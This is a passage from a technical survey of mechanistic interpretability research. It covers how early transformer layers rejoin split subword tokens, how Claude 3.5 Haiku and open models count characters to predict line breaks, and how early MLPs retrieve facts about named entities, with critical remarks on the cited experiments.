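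In pairs like "po|or" and "err|or", patching any component before layer 1 had no effect. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Three heads accounted for most of this. Patching head 27 alone closed 17%, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the 24% those two results add up to, so the heads reinforce each other.

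Patching the information these heads copy from the first piece reproduced almost all of the effect, whereas patching their attention weights changed almost nothing. The vectors written by the three heads have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, so attention moves the representation only slightly toward the whole word.

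In pairs like "fo|lder" and "fo|od", layer 1's attention outputs were nearly identical, and patching them closed only 1% of the gap. Patching layer 1's MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

The evidence for the MLP's role is less conclusive than that for attention's. The patched MLP output comes from a run that contained "lder" instead of "od", so it could move the result toward "folder" just by carrying information about "lder". Busigin and Pinter's control, a patch from an unrelated word, doesn't rule this out. A patch from another word ending in "lder" would be a better test. Busigin and Pinter do show that the MLP matters, since zeroing its output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

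Both patches also changed what the model predicted next. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's top prediction matched its top prediction after the intact word.

| Patch in layer 1 | Failed split | After the patch | After a patch from an unrelated word | Successful split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 3.5% | 27.6% | 3.9% | 60.4% |
| MLP output | 1.9% | 26.8% | 2.9% | 64.0% |

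Attention in early layers reads the previous token in all kinds of text, so the effect might have nothing to do with joining words. To check, Busigin and Pinter applied the attention patch to 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, paired like "the cat" and "a cat". These phrases have no single-token form, so the researchers measured similarity to the model's vector for the phrase from which they took the patch. By this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary phrases and 50.8% for split words. Compounds such as "social security" would be an informative intermediate case, since they consist of whole words but still need joining.

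### Transformation or retrieval

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about what the MLP does. They multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP at the last piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined, with no jump. They argue that this rules out the MLP retrieving a stored entry, as from a dictionary, and that it transforms its input continuously.

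The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because both accounts predict a smooth curve unless later layers react abruptly. If the MLP retrieved a stored vector m and added it to the residual stream h, scaling its output would give h + αm, and the direction of that vector also changes smoothly with α. Varying the attention signal that enters the MLP would be more informative, since it would show whether the output changes gradually or suddenly. Researchers would have to do this one word at a time, because an average over many words that jump at different points can also look smooth.

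The two accounts are also more similar than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the word in more than one layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that neurons in early layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Such a neuron activates only when enough of the right inputs arrive together, which is a kind of pattern recognition. If many of these neurons each respond to many phrases, their combined output can still vary gradually.

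The ablations are evidence against a single MLP containing the whole word. Canonicity was still 0.78 without layer 1's MLP, and removing layer 0's did about as much damage. Removing any one MLP above layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. These results may be compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues, who did severe damage by removing a few MLP outputs and thought that retrieval only began around layers 3–4. They chose which outputs to remove separately for each word. If the important layer varies from word to word, removing the same layer for all words would have little effect on average.

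### Longer words and the time joining takes

For two-piece words in Llama 2 7B, patching the entire residual stream at the last piece after layer 2 closed at least 80% of the gap. In the same model, Kaplan and colleagues could not reliably read artificially split words until about layer 8, and accuracy peaked at layer 15. The patch shows that information from the first piece has reached the last piece and that later layers can do the rest, but the word may not yet be assembled in a form that resembles its embedding. Lad and colleagues left open where detokenization ends, and the answer depends partly on whether a researcher means the point where the information arrives or the point where the word takes that form.

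Words split into more pieces take more layers to join, but not in proportion to the number of pieces. Busigin and Pinter paired words whose splits differ only in the first piece, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". Three-piece words reached the 80% mark at layer 5 and six-piece words at layer 6. Joining also took fewer layers when the differing piece was closer to the end of the word. Three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece reached the mark at layer 3.

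The middle pieces pass information along. Busigin and Pinter replaced the residual stream at each middle piece of a successful split with the stream from the failed split. These pieces were identical in both words, so any damage had to come from changing the information they had picked up from the first piece. In five-piece words, each middle piece mattered during a window of two or three layers, and the window was about one layer deeper for each successive piece, as expected if information moves from piece to piece, one layer at a time.

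Attention can also skip the middle pieces and read the first one directly, so the relay is only one of several routes. Corrupting all the middle pieces at once lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words, the drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting each middle piece alone, because each piece can partly make up for the loss of another. These parallel routes may be why additional pieces take so few extra layers.

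### Positional encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on twelve models and found both steps in all of them. The number of layers involved varied with the positional encoding. They report 1 to 5 for models with rotary encoding, the common method that rotates vectors, and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions. BLOOM falls in between and uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The table gives the first layer (counting from 0) at which patching the residual stream at the last piece closed at least 80% of the gap.

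| Model | Encoding | Total layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
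| OPT 1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned absolute | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Size doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B need the same number of layers even though the larger model has about 17 times as many parameters. Training data and tokenizer don't explain it either, because GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both and still show the difference. But these twelve existing models differ in many ways. To show that the encoding causes the difference, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with different encodings.

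Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distances can identify the previous position directly, while one with absolute positions must first determine which token is adjacent, but they say they have not tested this. Kamoda and colleagues' results complicate the explanation, because heads in GPT-2's first layer already favor nearby tokens. That preference may be too imprecise to pick out one particular neighbor. In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, so whatever information the first two layers of those models gather has little effect by that point.

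Models separate clearly by encoding when depth is counted in layers, but not when it is measured as a percentage of the stack. Pythia 1B reaches the 80% mark for two-piece words after 4 of its 16 layers (25%), and GPT-2 XL reaches it after 8 of 48 (17%). If joining takes a roughly fixed number of steps for a given encoding, a deeper model will finish it at a lower percentage. Comparing stages by relative depth, as most of the studies in the previous section do, could make the same process look earlier in one model than in another.

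Models also differ in what they have to compute to join the pieces. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) fed six models the two pieces of a word separately, added the resulting vectors and tested whether a single rotation could line up these sums with the vectors for whole words. The match was good through most layers of Gemma 2 9B and Aya Expanse 8B. In Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, it was only moderate at the embeddings and failed almost immediately afterward, but a rotation did work in the middle layers when the model read both pieces together. In Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon 7B, the match was good at first and got worse in later layers. Simple addition therefore comes close to the whole word in Gemma, while the Llama models have to process the pieces together. These results are compatible with every model using the same two steps, but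 the MLP may have much more to do in some models than in others.

### Predicting failure at layer 2

If joining is mostly an early process, the early layers should also reveal whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter sorted split words by canonicity, took the top and bottom fifths, and averaged the residual stream at the last piece for each group. This gave them a direction

d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / |μ_success − μ_failure|

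and they scored new words by how far their vectors point along it. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the probe separated words that would join well from words that would not with an AUROC of 0.94 when the model saw each word alone. A probe trained on words inside Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. Across the twelve models the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

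The direction learned from isolated words also worked on new words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91 at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. It worked less well in deeper layers, probably because the vector at the last piece by then contains a lot of information about the rest of the sentence.

These scores exclude the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart, so a detector would presumably do worse on all words. Busigin and Pinter propose using the probe to flag tokenization problems before the model finishes its answer.

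### When joining fails

All the words Busigin and Pinter tested also exist as single tokens, which their method requires because canonicity compares a split word with its intact form. But the tokenizer would never split these words in normal use. It mostly splits rare words, technical terms and names, which have no intact form to compare with. Training on "table" as one token many times may also have given the model a target for the split form to match, which rarer words lack.

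In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the attention pattern in the first few layers appeared in words that the tokenizer actually splits, and the model could usually repeat these words from a single vector. It is unknown whether the same heads and MLPs are responsible. The model could never repeat 22.6% of the words. It may not join these words, or it may join them in a form that doesn't work as an input.

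When joining fails, the model can treat the last piece as the beginning of another word. After "ad|vanced", Llama 2 7B predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance|d", its predictions include "raft" and "iet", which would turn the final "d" into "draft" or "diet". It also continues "show|n" with "ights", as in "nights", and "media|n" with "ation", as in "nation". Both splits of "advanced" spell the same word, so how well the model learned the word can't explain the difference.

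A model can often recover from unusual word splits when it has a whole prompt to work with. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models English questions with the words split into pieces at random. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. Models without instruction tuning failed, writing misspelled text such as "I aam glade". Zheng and colleagues think these models do understand the meaning but treat the odd splits as spelling mistakes and imitate them.

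Splitting text differently can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits starting from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

English is an easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. Random splits reduced performance by an average of 23.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. The losses were larger in languages where the tokenizer already breaks words into many pieces. Extra training on randomly split English text made the models more robust in other languages too, so at least part of the ability to handle unfamiliar splits doesn't depend on particular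 words.

These benchmarks don't show whether the models rebuild the words or manage without them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested this by giving models text split into single characters. They blocked attention between characters of the same original token from a chosen layer to the top. Accuracy on question-answering benchmarks fell sharply when the blocking began in an early layer, and much less when it began in a later one. Blocking this attention in the first five layers (of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B) also left fewer of the original tokens readable from the residual stream.

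In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues left attention unchanged and removed the direction for each recovered token from the residual stream. The importance of timing was clearest in Llama 3.2 3B. Only about a quarter of the original tokens were readable in its early layers, but removing them caused a large drop in accuracy. Many more became readable in the middle and later layers, and removing those had little effect. Splitting text into characters also hurt Llama far more than the other two models. Its accuracy on one set of science questions fell by 35.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for Gemma and 2.3 for Qwen. Llama recovered most of the words, but apparently too late for the layers that use them.

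## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to place line breaks

A model needs information from only one token back to join "mar" and "mots", but other tasks require a running total over a much longer stretch. Lines in old emails, source code and court rulings often break at a fixed width, and a model trained on such text has to predict where each break will come. The prediction depends on how many characters the line already contains, and the input doesn't include that count. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in 2024, predicts these breaks. They produced one of the most complete accounts of a computation that begins in a model's first layer and ends near its last.

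### Earlier findings about position

GPT-2 encodes absolute position with 1,024 learned vectors, one for each position. In the smallest version, each vector has 768 entries. Yedidia showed in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variation among the vectors, and that the positions lie along a helix in those dimensions. The helix is clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia examined. A reader of the post suggested that the helix arises because moving along it by a fixed number of positions is the same rotation from any starting point, so an attention head could look back a given number of tokens from anywhere in the text.

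MLP neurons in early layers also respond to position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models that encode absolute positions and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked for neurons whose activation depended on a token's position and hardly at all on the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, they found ten neurons that each responded to particular ranges of positions, and all ten were needed to cover the full 2,048. Larger models tracked position less precisely. Voita and colleagues also trained a small model without positional encoding, and it still developed neurons that indicated whether a token came before or after some point. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that position neurons in GPT-2 were concentrated in layers 0–2.

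All this concerns positions counted in tokens, which GPT-2 and OPT receive as part of their input. No model receives the number of characters since the last line break, and a token's position alone isn't enough to work it out because tokens vary in length.

### Counting with heads that can only average

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. Layer numbers below count from 0. Anthropic has not published the model's number of layers, so the paper gives later stages as relative depths.

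The main example has a limit of 50 characters. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long, and the next word is "aluminum". This word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the period after it, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues paired this prompt with one in which the atomic number is 50 and the next word, "tin", fits. The limit isn't given in either prompt, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines, each of which had room for its last word but not for the word after it.

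A token's embedding already reflects how many characters the token has. But an attention head can't simply add these lengths up, because its weights sum to one. It returns an average, and the average length of five tokens is about the same as that of ten.

The heads in layer 0 get around this by using the newline, the token that marks a line break. For the first s tokens of a line, a head attends only to the previous newline. After that it spreads its attention over as many as r recent tokens, and eventually the newline drops out of its range. The head's estimate of the character count depends on where its attention goes:

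all attention on the newline: estimate ≈ 4s

no attention on the newline: estimate ≈ 4(s + r)

The 4 is roughly the average length of a token in characters. The head adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. One layer 0 head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. With s = 4 and r = 8, its estimate would rise from about 16 characters to about 48 as the line grows. This head alone mostly distinguishes short lines from long ones. Other heads switch at different points, so the sum of the heads' outputs follows the true count much more closely.

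Gurnee and colleagues measured the accuracy of this sum with R², the share of the variation in the true count that an estimate explains. The five most important heads in layer 0 together reach 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads in layer 1 use much the same method, but they can also read layer 0's estimates and refine them.

The count is still imprecise after layer 1. Probes trained on the residual stream there have a typical error of five characters, which is more than the two characters by which "aluminum" misses the limit. The count becomes more precise through layers 2 and 3. Because many heads contribute to it, deleting one would probably make the count slightly less precise rather than destroy it.

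### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream over many tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace that captures 95% of their variation. Position along the curve represents the count. The "manifolds" in the paper's title are curves of this kind.

The researchers first found the count as ten sparse features. Each feature is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and widen as the count increases. At "called", where the count is 42, one active feature covers roughly 35–55 characters and another covers 45–65. The features mark points along the curve, and interpolating between neighboring points reproduces it closely.

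A curve allows the model to represent character counts with vectors that have similar lengths but point in different directions. If it stored counts along a straight line, it would have to represent them by vector length. Keeping 41 distinguishable from 42 would require a fixed gap between neighboring counts, making the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1. Transformer layers also rescale vectors to a standard size before processing them, which would erase much of the difference in length.

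The curve also makes it possible to compare two counts. An attention head compares vectors by taking their dot product. If the counts i and k were stored along a line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing as either count grows and has no peak where the two are equal. On a circle that represents T different counts,

v_i = (cos(2πi/T), sin(2πi/T))

v_i · v_k = cos(2π(i − k)/T)

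The dot product now depends only on the difference between the counts and is highest when the counts are equal. If the head first rotates one of the vectors by a fixed angle, the dot product instead peaks at a fixed difference, such as k − i = 5.

A plain circle is not precise enough, because with T = 150, two counts five characters apart still have a similarity of 0.98. More dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so the similarity falls off faster. The most precise scheme would give each of the 150 counts its own dimension, but the residual stream must also carry everything else the model computes. Gurnee and colleagues show mathematically that compressing this ideal scheme into a few dimensions produces a distinctive pattern, in which the similarity between two counts drops below zero as they get further apart and then partly recovers. The vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku have this pattern,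 which supports the view that the six-dimensional curve is a compromise between precision and the number of dimensions used.

Each layer 0 head's output lies almost along a straight line, so no single head could produce the curve. The curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together.

### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline, the model uses a partly different set of heads to count the characters since the previous newline, which gives the width of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the largest or give more weight to recent ones.

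Attention heads called boundary heads then compare the line width with the current character count. In the example, a boundary head at "called" compares the count stored at that token with the width stored at an earlier newline. The head's weights rotate the count curve relative to the width curve so that the two vectors line up when the count is slightly smaller than the width. The head therefore attends more strongly to the newline as the line approaches its limit. The same weights work for any width because the match depends only on the difference between the width and the count.

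A single boundary head cannot distinguish between some distances. In one closely studied group of three, one head produces similar outputs with 5 characters remaining and with 17. The other two respond most to changes at other distances, and the sum of the three outputs gives each distance its own place on a curve in two dimensions. The model has several such groups in different layers.

Features that represent an approaching line boundary appear about a third of the way up the model. Because the model has a limited number of sequential steps, it must compute both the line width and the current character count before that point.

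### Checking whether the next word fits

To decide on a line break, the model also needs the length of the word it is about to write. If that word is the name of the element with atomic number 13, the model must first work out that it is "aluminum", so the decision has to come much later than the counting.

Gurnee and colleagues looked at activations about 90% of the way up the model. They averaged them for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, and found that the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If r characters remain and the next word needs w, the line should break when

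w − r > 0

In the example, w − r = 10 − 8 = 2. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, a single flat boundary can separate the cases that call for a break from those that don't. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors arose because the researchers used the length of the actual next word, which was not always the one the model predicted.

The AUROC shows only that the answer is easy to read at this depth. The sparse features better indicate how the model arrives at it. In the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is a late one that raises the score of the newline and lowers the score of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for an approaching boundary. Another group of late features lowers the newline's score when the next word barely fits.

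Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to check the length of its most likely next word, not of every candidate. If it checked every candidate and moved probability from the words that were too long to the newline, the remaining words should have the same relative probabilities as in the text without line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues found that the predictions with and without line breaks were quite different.

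Early layers count the characters in the line, attention heads about a third of the way through the model compare its length with the limit, and late layers determine whether to break the line. This sequence fits the division-of-labor hypothesis better than the old one of grammar followed by meaning, because each step comes when its inputs are available. The model can count characters without understanding the sentence, but it needs that understanding to choose between "tin" and "aluminum".

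### Testing the account by intervening

Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions representing the character count from a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and changed little otherwise. Removing the directions for characters remaining had the same effect. The ablations therefore probably didn't just damage the model in general, but they don't show that the model uses the count in the way the researchers describe.

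Substituting one count for another is a more specific test. Let μ_c be the average activation over all tokens with count c. To make the model treat the line as c characters long, the researchers changed the activation at "called" to

patched = original − μ_42 + μ_c

and adjusted the previous word, "also", to match. They did this in three neighboring early layers. Changing the count was enough to change whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the substitution to the six dimensions of the curve. The words in the prompt were the same throughout, so the model must have been using the stored count. A similar substitution of the characters remaining also controlled the prediction. These are the most convincing results in the study, but they come from one prompt.

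Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the string "@@" when it appears in a git diff, a file that lists changes to computer code. Counting from "@@" makes sense in a diff but not in ordinary prose, so inserting it in prose should disturb the measurement. When they put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline. This "visual illusion", as they call it, also affected prompts that asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

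They then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most reduced the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that reduced it a lot were mostly code symbols, such as "||" and "}}", and the pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce it more. But code symbols might also reduce it by leading the model to treat the text as code, where line breaks follow different rules. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving the symbols in place would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the counting.

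### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the technology company T-Tech, used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and trained a probe at each layer of seven models to read the character count. For each model, the table shows the layer where the probe did best (apparently numbered from 0) and how much of the variation among the average activations lies in three dimensions.

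| Model | Total layers | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |

The curve replicated in most of these models, usually as a helix in three dimensions instead of a more complicated shape in six. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a probe could read the count almost perfectly after layer 1 (R² 0.985), but in every open model the probe worked best somewhere after the first two layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the best layer was about halfway up. The open models may still start counting before those layers.

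The four sizes of GPT-2 failed most clearly, predicting only 12–20% of line breaks correctly. Pythia 410M, though much smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64% correctly. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data, since GPT-2 may have been trained on little text with fixed line widths. Positional encoding is another possible cause, because GPT-2 was the only family in the comparison with learned absolute positions.

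The probe scores don't reliably indicate how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia 160M had a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M, yet it predicted only 36% of the breaks. Every Gemma 3 model that T-Tech tested predicted at least 64%, although the probe for Gemma 3 4B scored poorly.

T-Tech did not intervene on any model, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues intervened on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They also found the count most readable at layer 5 of 32 (R² = 0.86). When they removed the count's three main directions at that layer, the average error on 150-character lines rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect. These results confirm that an open model also relies on an early representation of the count.

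Their other experiments suggest that the model relies on more than the helix. They trained a small set of added weights in layers 0–5 to make the layer 5 activations fit an ideal helix, without rewarding the model for correct line breaks. Across widths up to 300 characters, the average error still fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. Copying the cleaner helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix that later layers use. Training the model to store the count as a plain number instead of a helix reduced the error almost as much, to 7.9.

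Part of the helix may come from the method of analysis. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, T-Tech found that the helix makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the test lines. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in the data, tends to produce waves that match the length of any smoothly changing sequence. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the R² of the fit to the helix dropped from 0.69 to 0.18. The evidence for boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on which counts the heads match with which widths.

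Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines at a fixed width and found evidence that the curve matters. The curve appeared at about the time the model began to place breaks accurately. Removing the directions that encode the count had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

### Counting down to other lengths

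Boundary heads have a close counterpart in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has 80 layers. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave it prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". By patching in activations from prompts with other target lengths, they found that the model stores the target length at the token "-word" from about layer 4 and last reads it there at layer 18. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears that length.

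The model uses the same heads when it has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues showed it random strings of equal length, each followed by a closing mark. Replacing the activations at the closing marks with those from a prompt with shorter strings made the model end its next string early. The heads compare the current position with the target length, which lie on two curves that line up when the position reaches the target, much as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two of the researchers also worked on the earlier study, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but it used a different company's model and a different task.

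To see where else the model uses these heads, the researchers searched a large collection of text for places where the heads' output resembled a countdown. They found this pattern in haiku and near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables. These examples show when the heads are active, but Dunefsky and colleagues tested causation only for the sentences and the random strings.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

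Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for rows and columns of tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether the pattern extends to other ordered quantities. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of numbers to the nearest power of ten in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers), Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) and Qwen3 4B (36 layers).

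Table columns came closest to the original result. Probes identified the column with at least 98% accuracy in all three models, and one direction accounted for more than 90% of the variation among the averages. Probes identified indentation with about 94% accuracy, but it needed two or three dimensions. Table rows needed one to four, depending on the model.

Number size did not fit the pattern. It took four or five dimensions, and the averages were in no clear order. In the two Gemma models, 6 to 12 of the 20 sparse features that varied most with size responded selectively to particular sizes, but none rose or fell steadily as the numbers got larger.

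Bassi and Tomar consider bracket depth a success because one direction again explained over 90% of the variation. But in Gemma 2 2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical and only depth 0 stood apart, so the main direction may largely show whether a token is inside any brackets. The probes also got only 53–57% of new examples right, against at least 99% of their training examples. An opening bracket looks the same at every depth, so a model has to count the earlier brackets to find the depth, just as it has to count characters to find the end of a line. This contradicts Bassi and Tomar's suggestion that models can read bracket depth from the token itself.

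The rotation of one curve relative to another also varied across models. Bassi and Tomar scored how much each attention head rearranged the distances between the average vectors, with 0 meaning no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B but 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The high-scoring heads in Qwen kept the indentation levels in order, but heads in the same model that rearranged the vectors for numbers did not preserve their order.

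Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main directions for each quantity with those from a token with a different value, and the probes' accuracy dropped sharply. This test is close to circular because the probes were trained to read the same information. They did not test whether the models then closed brackets in the wrong place or indented code incorrectly, so it is unknown whether the models use any of these representations the way Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count.

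## How early layers turn a name into facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku can count the characters in a line because they are all in the text. The fact that Michael Jordan played basketball may not be, so a model has to store it during training and then retrieve it using the tokens of his name.

Neither token is enough by itself. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith share a first name, but that doesn't make them any more likely to play the same sport. The model needs a joint test that responds to "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and not to either token alone. A single neuron can do this:

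activation = max(0, M + J − 1)

M is 1 if the first name is Michael, J is 1 if the last name is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise. The neuron activates only when both are 1.

The test gets harder when one neuron has to cover several people. If the neuron's input is a contribution from the first name plus one from the last name, then

input(Michael Jordan) + input(Tim Duncan) = input(Michael Duncan) + input(Tim Jordan)

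because both sides add up the same four contributions. Tim Duncan also played basketball. A neuron that activates for both players must therefore activate for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan as well, whoever they are.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) guess that models like GPT-3 know more facts than they have neurons, so a model probably can't avoid the problem by using a separate neuron for each person. Their team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how the early MLPs of Pythia 2.8B look up the sports of 1,500 athletes. They found where the lookup happens, but not how the neurons carry it out.

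### From name to answer in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues worked out, step by step, how a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J recall a fact. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

In their account, early MLPs first add many facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name, a step they call enrichment. Information about the question, here "is owned by", then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the relevant fact from the name's vector.

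To find the order in which information reaches the last token of the prompt, Geva and colleagues blocked its attention to other positions, several layers at a time. Blocking access to the name reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking access to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

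"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) measured how much information about a subject builds up at the last token of its name. It used the logit lens to convert the hidden state at that token into vocabulary scores, then calculated what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's token embeddings. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

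This measure counts related words whether or not they are correct. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues found better evidence that later layers need the enrichment when they gave later attention heads the name's vector from an early layer. The heads then extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

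In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the logit lens could read from the name's vector, so extraction involves more than copying the most prominent fact.

Early MLPs are an important store of facts, but some of the knowledge seems to be in the extracting heads. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked a token of the name directly to the answer. In GPT-2, most of these heads were in layers 24–45, the upper half of the model.

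The balance between MLPs and attention may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but found that factual associations in Qwen-based models were more concentrated in attention than in the MLPs.

### Reducing the task to five MLPs

Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, which the Google DeepMind team numbered from 0. The team used only baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt contained an example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

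The team worked backwards from the answer. One attention head, head 20 in layer 16, reads the sport from the last token of the name. Multiplying this head's weights by the output weights for the three sports produces a probe that needs no training. Used in place of the rest of the model, this probe identified the sport correctly 98% of the time.

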